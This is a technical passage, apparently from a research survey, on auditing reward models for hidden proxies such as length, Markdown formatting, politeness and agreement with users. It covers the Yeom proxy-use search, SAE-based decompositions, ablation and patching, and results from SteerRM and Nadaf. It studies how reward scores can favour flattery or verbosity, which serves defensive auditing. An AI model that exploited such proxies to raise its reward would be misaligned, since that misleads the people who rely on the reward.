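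To test for "sycophantic bias", Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and before 30% of each in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. This is good evidence that CausalRM resists a planted phrase, but it has little to do with sycophancy in the sense of agreeing with a user's mistake, because the phrase is the same whatever the user believes.

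The training doesn't ensure that the two parts match their names. The preference labels are the only signal for what belongs in $z^c$. If longer responses win more often, length helps to predict the labels, so the reward loss favours keeping it in $z^c$ and the adversary drives it out of $z^{nc}$. The split separates features that predict people's choices from those that don't, and a proxy by definition predicts them. The limit on $z^c$ may exclude weak cues, which could explain the results, but nothing in the method guarantees that it will. An auditor should therefore search $z^c$ for proxies, as they would the activations of any new reward model.

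### Matching the decomposition to the audit

An auditor with access to the preference data could start there, because the data's features may suggest possible proxies that nobody has named. For a reward model already in use, an SAE fitted to its activations is the best way to check whether those proxies affect the score. PCA is useful alongside the SAE. If a principal component with a large influence on the score tracks length and no group of SAE features does, the length signal is probably in the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Rated objectives suit developers who already know what they want to watch and can pay for the ratings.

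| Decomposition | Access needed | Labels needed | Cost in accuracy | Can it reveal an unnamed proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated objectives (ArmoRM) | Weights of a reward model to build on | A rating for each objective, plus preference pairs | None seen: 89.0 against 83.6 for the original model, with extra data | No, only attributes that someone rated |
| Reward model built on an SAE (SARM) | Weights of a language model | Preference pairs | None seen from an 8B model, unknown from a 3B model | Yes, if the auditor reads the texts behind the labels |
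| Selected SAE features (SparseRM) | Weights of a language model with a published SAE | About 1,000 preference pairs | Small or none against models trained on equally little data | Partly: it lists features but gives them no fixed contribution |
| SAE fitted to an existing reward model | Weights and activations | None | None, but part of the score stays in the leftover | Yes, unless the leftover hides it |
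| Features of the preference data | The data only | Preference pairs | Doesn't apply: the features capture 67% of a reward model's gain over guessing | Yes, but the auditor must confirm it in the reward model |
| Principal components of an existing reward model | Weights and activations | Response pairs, with or without labels | None, and no leftover | Rarely, because few components have a clear meaning |
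| Trained split (CausalRM) | Weights of a language model | Preference pairs | None seen: 1.7 to 2.6 points more accurate | No, it may reduce a proxy's effect without identifying it |

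## Searching the features for proxies, with a worked example

Once the reward is a sum of feature contributions, the auditor can look for a group of features that acts as a proxy. Checking features one at a time is quick but misses a signal spread over several of them. Checking every group takes too long, because just 90 features can form about 10²⁷ groups. The search that Datta and colleagues use for decision trees has the same problem with weighted sums such as logistic regression. It tries every way of splitting a program into two parts, and the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of terms in the sum.

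Yeom and colleagues avoid this by adapting the definition of proxy use to linear regression, where the search becomes an optimisation problem. A linear regression model multiplies each column of a table, such as income or education, by a coefficient and adds up the results. In a reward model, each feature's contribution replaces the product of a column and its coefficient.

### Components, association and influence

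Write the reward as $R = c_1 + \dots + c_n$, where $c_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. A component is any sum of the form

$$P = \alpha_1 c_1 + \dots + \alpha_n c_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

A weight of 1 includes a feature's whole contribution, 0 leaves it out, and 0.5 includes half of it. Fractions matter because part of a contribution can make a better proxy than all or none of it. Yeom and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two inputs. The first is too weakly associated with the protected attribute and the second has too little influence, but 70% of the first plus all of the second passes both tests. The definition has no negative weights because the reward only adds contributions.

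For an attribute $Z$, such as length, association is the squared correlation:

$$\mathrm{Asc}(P,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Influence is the component's variance as a share of the reward's variance:

$$\mathrm{Infl}(P) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Yeom and colleagues adapt the swapping test to numerical outputs by measuring the average squared change in the output rather than how often a swap changes it. This average equals $2\,\mathrm{Var}(P)$, and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole model gives the ratio above. They also prove that variance is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that is never negative, is zero only for constants, and adds up when two components are uncorrelated. No such measure could add up for every pair of components, because $P$ and $-P$ sum to zero even when each varies.

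Influence can be greater than 1. If two contributions partly cancel, the whole reward varies less than either of its parts.

As in the original definition, the model has proxy use of $Z$ if at least one component reaches both thresholds, $\epsilon$ for association and $\delta$ for influence. Setting every weight to 1 gives the reward itself, which has an influence of 1. A strong correlation between reward and length therefore also counts as proxy use, and an outside test could find it. The search also covers components whose association with length disappears in the total reward.

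### A cone around the attribute

Each quantity in the search can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the two quantities, and adding contributions means laying their arrows end to end.

A component passes the association test if its arrow points close enough to the direction of the attribute's arrow, or to the opposite direction. The allowed directions form a pair of cones, which extend 77° from the attribute's axis when $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 23° when $\epsilon = 0.85$. The components fill a slanted box, with one corner at zero and the complete reward at the opposite corner. The most influential component that passes the test is the point farthest from zero that lies in both the box and one of the cones.

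Yeom and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{Var}(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1, \quad \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(P)} \le \frac{s\,\mathrm{Cov}(P,Z)}{\sqrt{\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}}$$

The auditor solves the optimization problem once with $s = 1$, for components that rise with the attribute, and once with $s = -1$, for those that fall as it rises. If both solutions are truly optimal, the model has a proxy exactly when at least one of them has an influence of at least $\delta$.

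The true optimum is hard to find. An algorithm looking for the farthest point can get stuck at one that is farther out than its neighbours but not the farthest overall, and problems of this type are NP-hard in general. Stopping early can make the search miss a proxy but not falsely flag one, because the auditor can always compute the association and influence of whatever component the solver returns. For example, on Chicago police data, one run of the exact problem stopped early at an influence of 0.0065, although a component with 0.0080 existed.

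The approximate version replaces the variance with a simpler quantity:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{SD}(c_i) \quad \text{subject to the same constraints}$$

This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves quickly and reliably. The standard deviation of a sum is never greater than the sum of the standard deviations, so the new objective never underestimates a component's influence. If its maximum is below $\sqrt{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$ for both values of $s$, the model has no proxy. If the maximum is higher, the auditor checks whether the component that the solver returned is a proxy. If it isn't, another component still might be.

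The approximation therefore misses no proxies, but it can give false alarms. In the Chicago model, which had eight inputs, it generally overestimated influence by a factor of three to four. The overestimate can be much larger when there are many features. For the 100 weak length features described at the start, each sharing 1% of its variance with length, the estimate for their sum is 50 times the true influence.

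The association constraint gives another upper limit, which requires no optimisation. Squaring both sides shows that any component inside the cone satisfies

$$\mathrm{Infl}(P) \le \frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

where $K$ is the sum of all the positive covariances between contributions and $Z$ (or all the negative ones, for $s = -1$). For the 100 weak features with $\epsilon = 0.5$, this limit is less than 1% above the true value. It becomes loose when $\epsilon$ is small, so an auditor should compute both limits and use the lower one.

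### Race and predicted crime

Yeom and colleagues tested the method on Communities and Crimes, a dataset that combines census figures and FBI crime statistics for 1,994 places in the United States. They removed the columns that measure race directly and those with missing data, then trained a linear regression on the remaining 90 columns to predict the rate of violent crime. The protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of White residents.

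Its association with the actual crime rate was 0.48, and its association with the model's predictions was 0.65. The search took less than a second and found a component made from 58 of the 90 inputs, with an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The best single input had an association of only 0.73, so an audit that checked columns one by one would have underestimated how closely part of the model tracks race. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because in a dataset of this size 90 unrelated columns would explain only about 5% of the variance by chance.

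Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so its variance was 14.5 times that of the complete model. The other terms cancel most of it. Such cancellation is common when inputs overlap, because a regression can give two nearly identical columns large coefficients of opposite sign. The predictions stay reasonable as long as the columns vary together. If they stop doing so in a new place, a component this large could change the prediction greatly.

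### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A reward model has four features, and the suspect attribute $Z$ is length, scaled to variance 1. The first two features might respond to lists and background detail, the third might penalise repetition, and the fourth measures correctness. The noise terms are independent of length and of each other.

| Part of the reward | Formula | Variance | Association with length | Influence |
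|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 0.5Z + noise (variance 0.75) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| $c_2$ | 0.5Z + noise (variance 0.75) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| $c_3$ | −0.8Z + noise (variance 0.36) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| $c_4$ | Correctness, independent of length | 2.00 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Whole reward | 0.2Z + noise (variance 3.86) | 3.90 | 0.01 | 1 |
| $c_1 + c_2$ | Z + noise (variance 1.50) | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

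The effects of length on the whole reward add up to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the correlation between reward and length is 0.2/√3.90 = 0.10. Someone testing the reward model from outside might well dismiss a correlation this small. Yet $c_1 + c_2$ has an association of 0.40 and an influence of 0.64. If we replaced both contributions with their values from other responses to the same prompt, the higher-scoring response in a pair would change about 34% of the time, assuming normally distributed contributions.

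Suppose the auditor sets $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.5$. No single feature passes both thresholds. Features $c_1$ and $c_2$ fail both, $c_3$ isn't influential enough, and $c_4$ has no association with length. But the sum of $c_1$ and $c_2$ easily passes both.

Solving the exact problem for several values of $\epsilon$ gives a fuller picture:

| $\epsilon$ | Most influential component that rises with length | Influence | Most influential component that falls with length | Influence |
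|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $c_1 + c_2 + c_4$ | 1.15 | $c_3 + c_4$ | 0.77 |
| 0.30 | $c_1 + c_2 + 0.65c_4$ | 0.85 | $c_3 + 0.75c_4$ | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | $c_1 + c_2$ | 0.64 | $c_3 + 0.55c_4$ | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | None | – | $c_3 + 0.18c_4$ | 0.27 |

Correctness is unrelated to length, but it appears in most of these components because the problem maximises influence. The solution therefore includes as much of any large contribution as the association threshold allows. An auditor who treated every feature in the 0.20 row as part of the length proxy would delete the reward for correct answers. Raising $\epsilon$ removes the unrelated features. At 0.40 only $c_1$ and $c_2$ remain on the rising side, and above that no rising component qualifies.

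The approximate problem also returns $c_1 + c_2$ at $\epsilon = 0.40$, but it estimates their influence as 1.03 instead of 0.64. With $\delta = 0.8$, this would be a false alarm. The covariance-based limit is exactly 0.64 here, so it would rule out the false alarm.

A common alternative is a linear probe, a regression that predicts the attribute from the model's internal values. In this example, a probe could explain 71% of the variance in length, more than any component, by adding $c_1$ and $c_2$ and subtracting $c_3$. But the reward adds $c_3$, so the probe's prediction isn't part of the reward. A probe measures how well the features predict length, whereas the component search is limited to combinations that form part of the score.

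Now suppose $c_3$ drops to zero on new prompts, perhaps because it detects repetition in prose and the new prompts ask for code. The remaining reward is $Z$ plus noise, with a total variance of 4.50. Its covariance with length rises from 0.2 to 1, and its correlation with length rises from 0.10 to 0.47. By the rule that Shapira and colleagues proved for weak optimisation, the policy's responses would then lengthen five times as fast. The search can't predict whether $c_3$ will drop to zero, but it does identify the two features that $c_3$ would no longer offset.

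### Comparing responses within prompts

Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so the auditor should collect several responses to each prompt. For each response, they record how much each feature and the SAE's reconstruction error contribute to the reward, and they measure the attribute. They then subtract from each value its average across that prompt's responses.

Taking differences between two responses to the same prompt gives the same results. All the variances and covariances double, so the ratios don't change.

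Attributes can be correlated. If confident answers tend to be shorter, a search for confidence may return a proxy for length. To control for length, as Movva and colleagues did, an auditor can predict the confidence ratings from length within prompts and use the part that length doesn't explain as $Z$.

Squared correlation also captures only linear relationships. A feature that rewards medium-length answers over both short and long ones could have zero correlation with word count. Repeating the search with another version of the attribute, such as how far each answer's length is from the average for its prompt, would catch such a feature.

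### Searching on one half, measuring on the other

The search selects the most influential combination of features among those that appear associated with the attribute, so it will also pick up chance correlations. Suppose 1,000 features of equal variance are unrelated to length, and the auditor has 10,000 pairs of responses. About half the features will have a slight positive correlation with length by chance. Adding these up gives a component with an association of about 0.03 and an influence of 0.5. Better weights raise the association to about 0.05.

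The auditor should therefore split the prompts in two, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same half, then search for components on one half and use the other half to measure their association and influence. Datta and colleagues similarly split the data used to train a model from the data used to look for proxies. An audit of a reward model needs both splits.

A component that stood out by chance will have almost no association in the second half of the data. A real one will keep most of its association, but measuring it precisely takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent pairs, an association of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.08. With 10,000 pairs, the interval narrows to roughly 0.04 to 0.06.

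Much less data may be enough to decide which attributes to investigate. *BiasReducer* ranks seven attributes by their effect on the reward model's scores for a given dataset. With 100 examples from each part of the dataset, it made the same choice as with the full data in 89% of trials, and with 200 examples, in 97%. But choosing among seven attributes is statistically far easier than choosing weights for thousands of features.

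### Setting the thresholds

Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. This limit is less strict than it sounds because association and influence are both squared quantities. Association is a squared correlation, so 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. If a component is uncorrelated with the rest of the reward and everything is normally distributed, an influence of 0.05 changes which of two responses scores higher about 10% of the time.

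The mathematics does not set a threshold. Sharma describes the same problem in lending, where companies sort variables into low, medium and high risk without clear numerical guidance from regulators. Sharma suggests comparing variables with features that experts have already accepted. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, but lenders may still use them. For a reward model, an auditor could measure the association and influence of a feature that the developers want to keep, such as one for worked steps, and use these as reference points. Yeom and colleagues similarly suggest comparing $\delta$ with the influence of individual inputs.

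An auditor can also estimate how strong a result the search would find by chance. They shuffle the attribute's values among the responses to each prompt, which breaks any real connection with the features, and rerun the whole search. After a few hundred shuffles, they can compare the real result with the strongest 5% of the shuffled ones. This comparison accounts for the number of features and for the search itself. An ordinary significance test is valid only if the auditor chose the component in advance.

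Reporting the maximum influence at several values of $\epsilon$, as in the worked example, is more informative than giving a single verdict, because a reader who prefers a different threshold can see whether the conclusion would change.

### Tens of thousands of sparse features

Regression on 90 columns takes little computation, but the covariance matrix for the 65,536 features of SARM, the reward model by Zhang and colleagues, would have 4.3 billion entries. Few features are active for any given response, so an auditor can avoid building the matrix by computing a component's value for each response and measuring the variance of those values. The auditor can also drop features that are never active, because they have no variance.

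At the usual 5% significance level, about 3,300 of 65,536 unrelated features would appear to be associated with length by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 pairs, a feature would then need a correlation of only about 0.05 to be significant, which is an association of 0.0025. Even trivial associations can therefore be significant, so the thresholds for association and influence matter more.

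The correction doesn't protect against chance matches in a search over combinations of features. With more features than pairs, the auditor can usually find weights that match length perfectly in the first half of the data but don't predict it in the second, at least if negative weights are allowed. The limits on $\alpha_i$ reduce this risk but don't remove it, so the auditor has to shorten the list of features before the search.

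*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) shows one way to do this. Enkhbayar searched for features related to positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE with 32,768 features for a small language model, Pythia-70M. The method needs more samples than features, so he kept only the 512 most active features. For each one he made a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about sentiment beyond what the real features contain. He then fitted a regression on the features and knockoffs together, and selected a feature only if it was clearly more useful than its knockoff. This selected 129 features, and the procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries among them to 10%.

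That guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for features that are usually zero. Enkhbayar also describes the 75% of features that failed as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can fail because its signal is weak or because other features contain the same information. Redundant features still matter in a proxy search because they can add up to a large component.

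Selecting features by activity could also discard rare but important ones. Enkhbayar's third-strongest feature was active on only 5% of the sentences. An auditor would do better to rank features by the size of their covariance with the attribute, because the limit on influence depends on the sum of these covariances. If that sum is small enough for the discarded features, they can't form a proxy among themselves. The auditor should rank the features using only the first half of the data, then recompute the discarded features' sum on the second half, keeping the signs from the first. Otherwise, errors in thousands of tiny covariances would inflate the sum.

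Sharma's test is a useful addition for rare features. It examines one variable at a time, and each component is a single variable, so an auditor can apply the test to the components the search returns. The result is unreliable if the range of values contains very few responses. If half of all responses agree with the user, a feature active on only five responses has a 1 in 32 chance that all five agree. Among 1,000 such features, about 31 would look like perfect signs of agreement. Sharma recommends confidence intervals and a correction for the number of ranges tested.

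### Has anyone tried this on a reward model?

No published study appears to have run the search by Yeom and colleagues on a reward model. The evidence that it works comes from regressions on crime data, and its performance on SAE features is unknown.

*BiasReducer* is the closest published work. It trains an SAE-like network on differences in activations between preferred and rejected responses, and assigns one coordinate of that network to each attribute. With a plain SAE, using the coordinate that best matched each attribute, the average correlation on new data was only 0.26 (an association of about 0.07 when squared). Training the coordinates with measured attributes and controlled rewrites raised the correlation to 0.55. The plain SAE's result is a good reason to search for combinations of features, because there may be no single feature that represents an attribute well.

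*BiasReducer* also ranks attributes by two measures that resemble association and influence. The first is the covariance between the reward and the attribute's coordinate. The second is how much the scores change when the method edits the reward head so that it depends less on that attribute. On one benchmark, the combined ranking included the most effective edit in 86% of cases, compared with 71% to 74% for either measure alone.

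However, both measures could fail when the effects of different features on the reward cancel out. The size of the edit is proportional to the covariance between the whole reward and the attribute's coordinate, measured on the data used to build the edits. In the worked example, a coordinate that tracked length perfectly would have a covariance of only 0.2 with the reward, because $c_3$ offsets most of the effect of $c_1$ and $c_2$. Length would therefore rank low on both measures, even though it has a strong proxy in the model.

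*SteerRM* (2026) uses an ordinary SAE to find format-related features in existing reward models. It identifies these features by comparing pairs of responses that differ in format or style, then suppresses them when the model scores a response. It searches for features that respond to one kind of attribute, but does not apply the joint test of association and influence to weighted combinations of features.

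SARM would be a good first test of the full search because its features account for the entire score and length is easy to measure.

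## Testing whether a flagged feature drives the reward

The search finds components that make up a large part of the sum. Changing one in the running model may not change the score by the amount it contributes to that sum, depending on what lies between the component and the reward head.

In SARM, the reward head that Zhang and colleagues trained reads the SAE features directly, so setting a feature to zero removes exactly its contribution to the reward. The same is true of an SAE fitted to the activations that enter an existing reward head. In both cases, removing a feature only subtracts its contribution from the reward, which gives the auditor no new information.

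A feature at an earlier layer can also affect the score indirectly, because every later layer can use it as input. Suppose a length feature at layer 12 makes a direct contribution of 1.0 to the score but also causes a later layer to subtract 0.6. Removing the feature then lowers the score by only 0.4.

A feature's association with high reward is even weaker evidence that it drives the reward. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. A small set of features separated the two groups cleanly, but these features mostly tracked whether the attempt was complete rather than reasoning. 99% of the high-reward attempts contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others, and a classifier that saw only word patterns separated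 the groups with an AUC of 0.83. Nagilla and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so it's also unknown whether these features affect anything.

### Ablation, patching and graded doses

Ablation sets a feature to a fixed value, usually zero or its average, and reruns the rest of the model. If the feature has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the auditor replaces the layer's activations $h$ with

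$$h' = h - (f_i - v)\,d_i$$

where $v$ is the fixed value. This edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The change in score shows how much the score depends on the feature's current value. Since only differences within a prompt matter, the auditor should ablate the feature in both responses and see how far the gap between their scores moves.

Activation patching copies the value from another response instead. If giving response A the feature value from response B shrinks A's reward lead over B, the difference in that feature accounts for part of the lead. The squared change in reward, averaged over many random swaps between responses to the same prompt, is the influence used in the definition of proxy use. Patching measures it in the running model instead of in the sum.

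The auditor can also add a direction $v$ to the activations at different strengths, $h + \alpha v$, and plot the score against $\alpha$. The plot shows the sign and size of the effect, and whether it is proportional to $\alpha$. But real text may never move the activations as far as this test does. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage tests have the same weakness.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. Let $a$ be a unit's activation on one text and $a'$ its activation on a partner text. A dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

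$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a'-a)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the feature's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between the activations of the two texts, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. The dose that zero ablation applies depends on the two activations. If the text's activation is 3 and its partner's is 0, zeroing the feature is the same as swapping. If they are 3 and 1, zeroing is a dose of −2, which puts the activation twice as far from the midpoint as it is in either text.

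Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on judging whether statements were true. As they changed the dose on the units that carried the judgement, the effects of later units followed a nearly straight line for doses between −1 and 1. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Below −1, the effects levelled off. An auditor should therefore keep doses within the range that real responses produce.

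### Contributions and patching effects in two reward models

Nadaf tested whether large contributions predict large effects in ArmoRM and in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Both models have 32 layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block. For each of the 64 blocks, Nadaf calculated the contribution to the score, which the paper calls attribution. To measure the block's effect, Nadaf then scored the preferred response with that block's output copied from the rejected response. If the two measures ranked the blocks identically by size, their rank correlation would be 1.

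| Response pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The largest contributions came from the last blocks of the model. The last MLP block was among the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs on every dimension, in both models. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP blocks contributed 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLP blocks (30.3 and 11.5 points) and the first attention block (6.1) had the largest effects.

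Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy. If several paths carry the same information, the others still supply it when one is removed, so a block can contribute a lot and still be dispensable. The first layers have no such substitutes because all later layers build on them.

Redundancy of this kind is well documented in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Three attention heads help it produce the correct name. Removing all three changed the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

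Ahmad and colleagues explain such results differently. Some later units act as counterweights, which always oppose the signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. The later layer that subtracts 0.6 from the length feature's effect is also a counterweight. The distinction matters to an auditor because a backup can keep a length bonus going after the ablation, whereas a counterweight means that the bonus was smaller all along.

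Some difference between early and late layers is also normal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that early layers in a language model have large total effects but almost no direct effect on the output, while very late layers have only a direct effect.

None of this explains why patching the last MLP block would do almost nothing. Only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it, and neither can act as a backup. If the block adds 5.6 points more to the preferred response than to the rejected one, swapping its output at the final token should change the score considerably. A more likely cause is how Nadaf's software handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its final token, the only one the reward head reads, keeps its original activations, so patching the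 last block has no effect whatever the block contributes.

The large early effects may be partly artificial too. Copying first-layer outputs between two different responses gives the later layers the wrong words at many positions. The 30.3-point change is almost five times the average gap between responses on Skywork's helpfulness pairs (6.4), so it probably shows that the copying disrupted the model's calculation more than it shows why one response won.

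Patching took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the contributions, and Nadaf ran it on only one pair per dimension. With so few pairs, the negative averages are too uncertain to show that contributions and effects are inversely related, and on ArmoRM's correctness pair the ordinary correlation was positive, at 0.42. An auditor still can't assume that a large contribution means a large effect, but these six results are weak evidence about how often the two differ.

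An auditor can use Nadaf's software to check whether an edit has pushed the activations outside their normal range. By default, it flags any activation vector more than 2 units from the average, using a distance that accounts for how the activations vary together. But for a vector of 4,096 normally distributed activations, the typical distance is about 64, so this cut-off would flag nearly every ordinary response. Setting the cut-off from the distances of unedited activations would make the check usable.

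Redundancy is also a reason to ablate a component's features together as well as one by one. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one part at a time generally can't establish whether its effect would stay the same after another part changed. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they predicted between two parts was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both at once. But effects often do stay about the same. Between two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, changing one altered the other's effect by a median of only 2.6%.

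### Conflicting evidence on agreement

Two of Nadaf's other experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, Nadaf extracted a direction for each of six concepts by averaging the difference in activations between texts with and without the concept, then added the direction in doses from −2 to 2. In Skywork, the agreement direction had a cosine similarity of 0.340 with the reward head, and the score rose by about 1.0 per unit of dose. In the other, Skywork gave a lower score to an answer that flattered the user by agreeing with a false claim than to one that honestly corrected it.

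Both results are weak. The comparison of flattery and correction used only two pairs. Its effect size, −5.82, is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With two pairs, a value this large mainly means that the two differences were similar.

By default, the dosing experiment added each concept's direction at the final layer, where the score is close to a weighted sum of the activations. Adding a direction there raises the score in proportion to its alignment with the head, almost by definition. For all six concepts in Skywork, dividing the slope of score against dose by the alignment gives about 2.9. The straight lines therefore add little to what the alignments already show. Adding the direction at a middle layer would be a real test, because the later layers could then respond to it.

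Confidence and hedging are nearly opposite concepts, yet their directions both raise Skywork's score. Their alignments of 0.261 and 0.245 are far larger than the cosine of about 0.016 in size that is typical of two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space. All six directions probably share something else that raises the score. Perhaps the example texts that show a concept are also fuller answers.

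If both findings hold up, the most likely explanation is that agreement and correctness affect the reward separately. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. Suppose agreement adds 1 point and correctness adds 3. When the user is right, agreeing scores 4 points more than disagreeing. When the user is wrong, agreeing earns 1 point and disagreeing earns 3, so agreeing scores 2 points less. A test that includes only mistaken users would show a penalty for agreement, even though agreement itself adds to the reward.

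An auditor can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of correctness by writing an agreeing and a disagreeing response for two cases, one where the user is right and one where the user is wrong. Suppose the agreeing response scores 4 points higher than the disagreeing one when the user is right and 2 points lower when the user is wrong, giving gaps of 4 and −2. If the two effects are additive, the agreement bonus is the average of the gaps, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and the correctness bonus is half their difference, (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Ablating a genuine agreement feature should lower both gaps by about the same amount.

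### Zeroing ten formatting features

*SteerRM* is the most complete published test of SAE features in existing reward models. It starts with 500 pairs of responses on coding, maths, reasoning and general chat. For each pair, GPT-4.1 mini wrote an answer in Markdown, then removed the formatting without changing the words.

*SteerRM* used published SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features per layer. The SAEs reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in layers 0 to 9, so the search covered just those layers. For each feature $j$, it measured how much the average activation differed between the two versions of each answer, then computed a strength–stability score:

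$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar\mu_j$ is the mean difference and $\bar\sigma_j$ measures how much the difference varies between pairs, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A high score means the feature responds to Markdown strongly and consistently. A feature that responds only to tables could score poorly, because most answers have no table.

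The score measures only association, since it is calculated without the reward. To test whether the features affect the reward, *SteerRM* set the ten highest-scoring features to zero and rescored the responses in RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer has better formatting in the easy split, the incorrect answer has better formatting in the hard split, and both have the same formatting in the normal split.

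| Reward model | Easy, before and after | Normal, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9% → 83.9% | 74.9% → 74.1% | 47.3% → 56.5% |
| QRM | 87.8% → 81.1% | 73.4% → 71.2% | 47.5% → 54.9% |
| URM | 83.9% → 78.3% | 73.7% → 73.0% | 53.7% → 61.0% |
| AllenAI, from base Llama | 85.5% → 81.3% | 73.3% → 71.8% | 51.0% → 54.4% |
| AllenAI, from instruction-tuned Llama | 90.7% → 87.1% | 75.8% → 75.1% | 43.8% → 50.1% |
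| Tulu 3 | 91.9% → 86.4% | 73.8% → 73.6% | 33.9% → 44.2% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard split, but fell by 5.1 points on the easy split and 1.0 on the normal split. This is expected if the features carry a bonus for formatting, because removing the bonus should lower accuracy where formatting favored the right answer and raise it where formatting favored the wrong one. A Gemma-based reward model showed the same pattern, gaining 5.7 points on the hard split and losing 4.3 on the easy one.

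The average gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so about 70% of it remained. Length probably explains part of the rest. On a different reward model, FsfairX, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* found that correcting for length alone raised hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% and lowered easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%.

*SteerRM* replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so its edit also deletes the reconstruction error. In layers 0 to 9, reconstruction alone moved Skywork's scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points. To isolate the effect of the ten features, an auditor would compare the edited model with one that uses the same reconstruction but zeroes no features, or subtract the features from the original activations.

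Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1 to 3. The search couldn't have found any after layer 9, but *Debiasing Reward Models* examined every layer of two reward models and also found that most neurons correlated with surface attributes were in early layers. Early layers are a plausible place for features that detect markup. For example, one feature in layer 3 responds to the double asterisks around bold text, although its automatic label describes passages that highlight key features of items. The location shows where the model detects formatting, but a later layer may determine how much that formatting affects the reward.

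The same features can also affect reward models differently. *SteerRM* took the ten features found in Skywork and zeroed them in the Tulu 3 reward model. Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, so Tulu 3 apparently uses these features for more than rewarding formatting. An auditor should therefore repeat the ablation for each reward model, even if two models share an SAE.

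With 50 pairs, only three of the ten selected features matched those selected with all 500, and Skywork's hard accuracy rose by 0.8 points. With 100 pairs, six matched and hard accuracy rose by 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 points with all 500. *SteerRM* describes 100 pairs as enough for comparable performance, which is true of overall accuracy, but most of the reduction in bias required more pairs.

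*SteerRM* also tested politeness, a bias unrelated to formatting, by adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 maths and coding questions. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. After *SteerRM* zeroed the politeness features it found, accuracy on the polite versions was 66.0%. This is encouraging, but the original drop was only nine questions. Running the edited model on the original answers as well would show whether the edit removed the effect of politeness or improved accuracy for some other reason.

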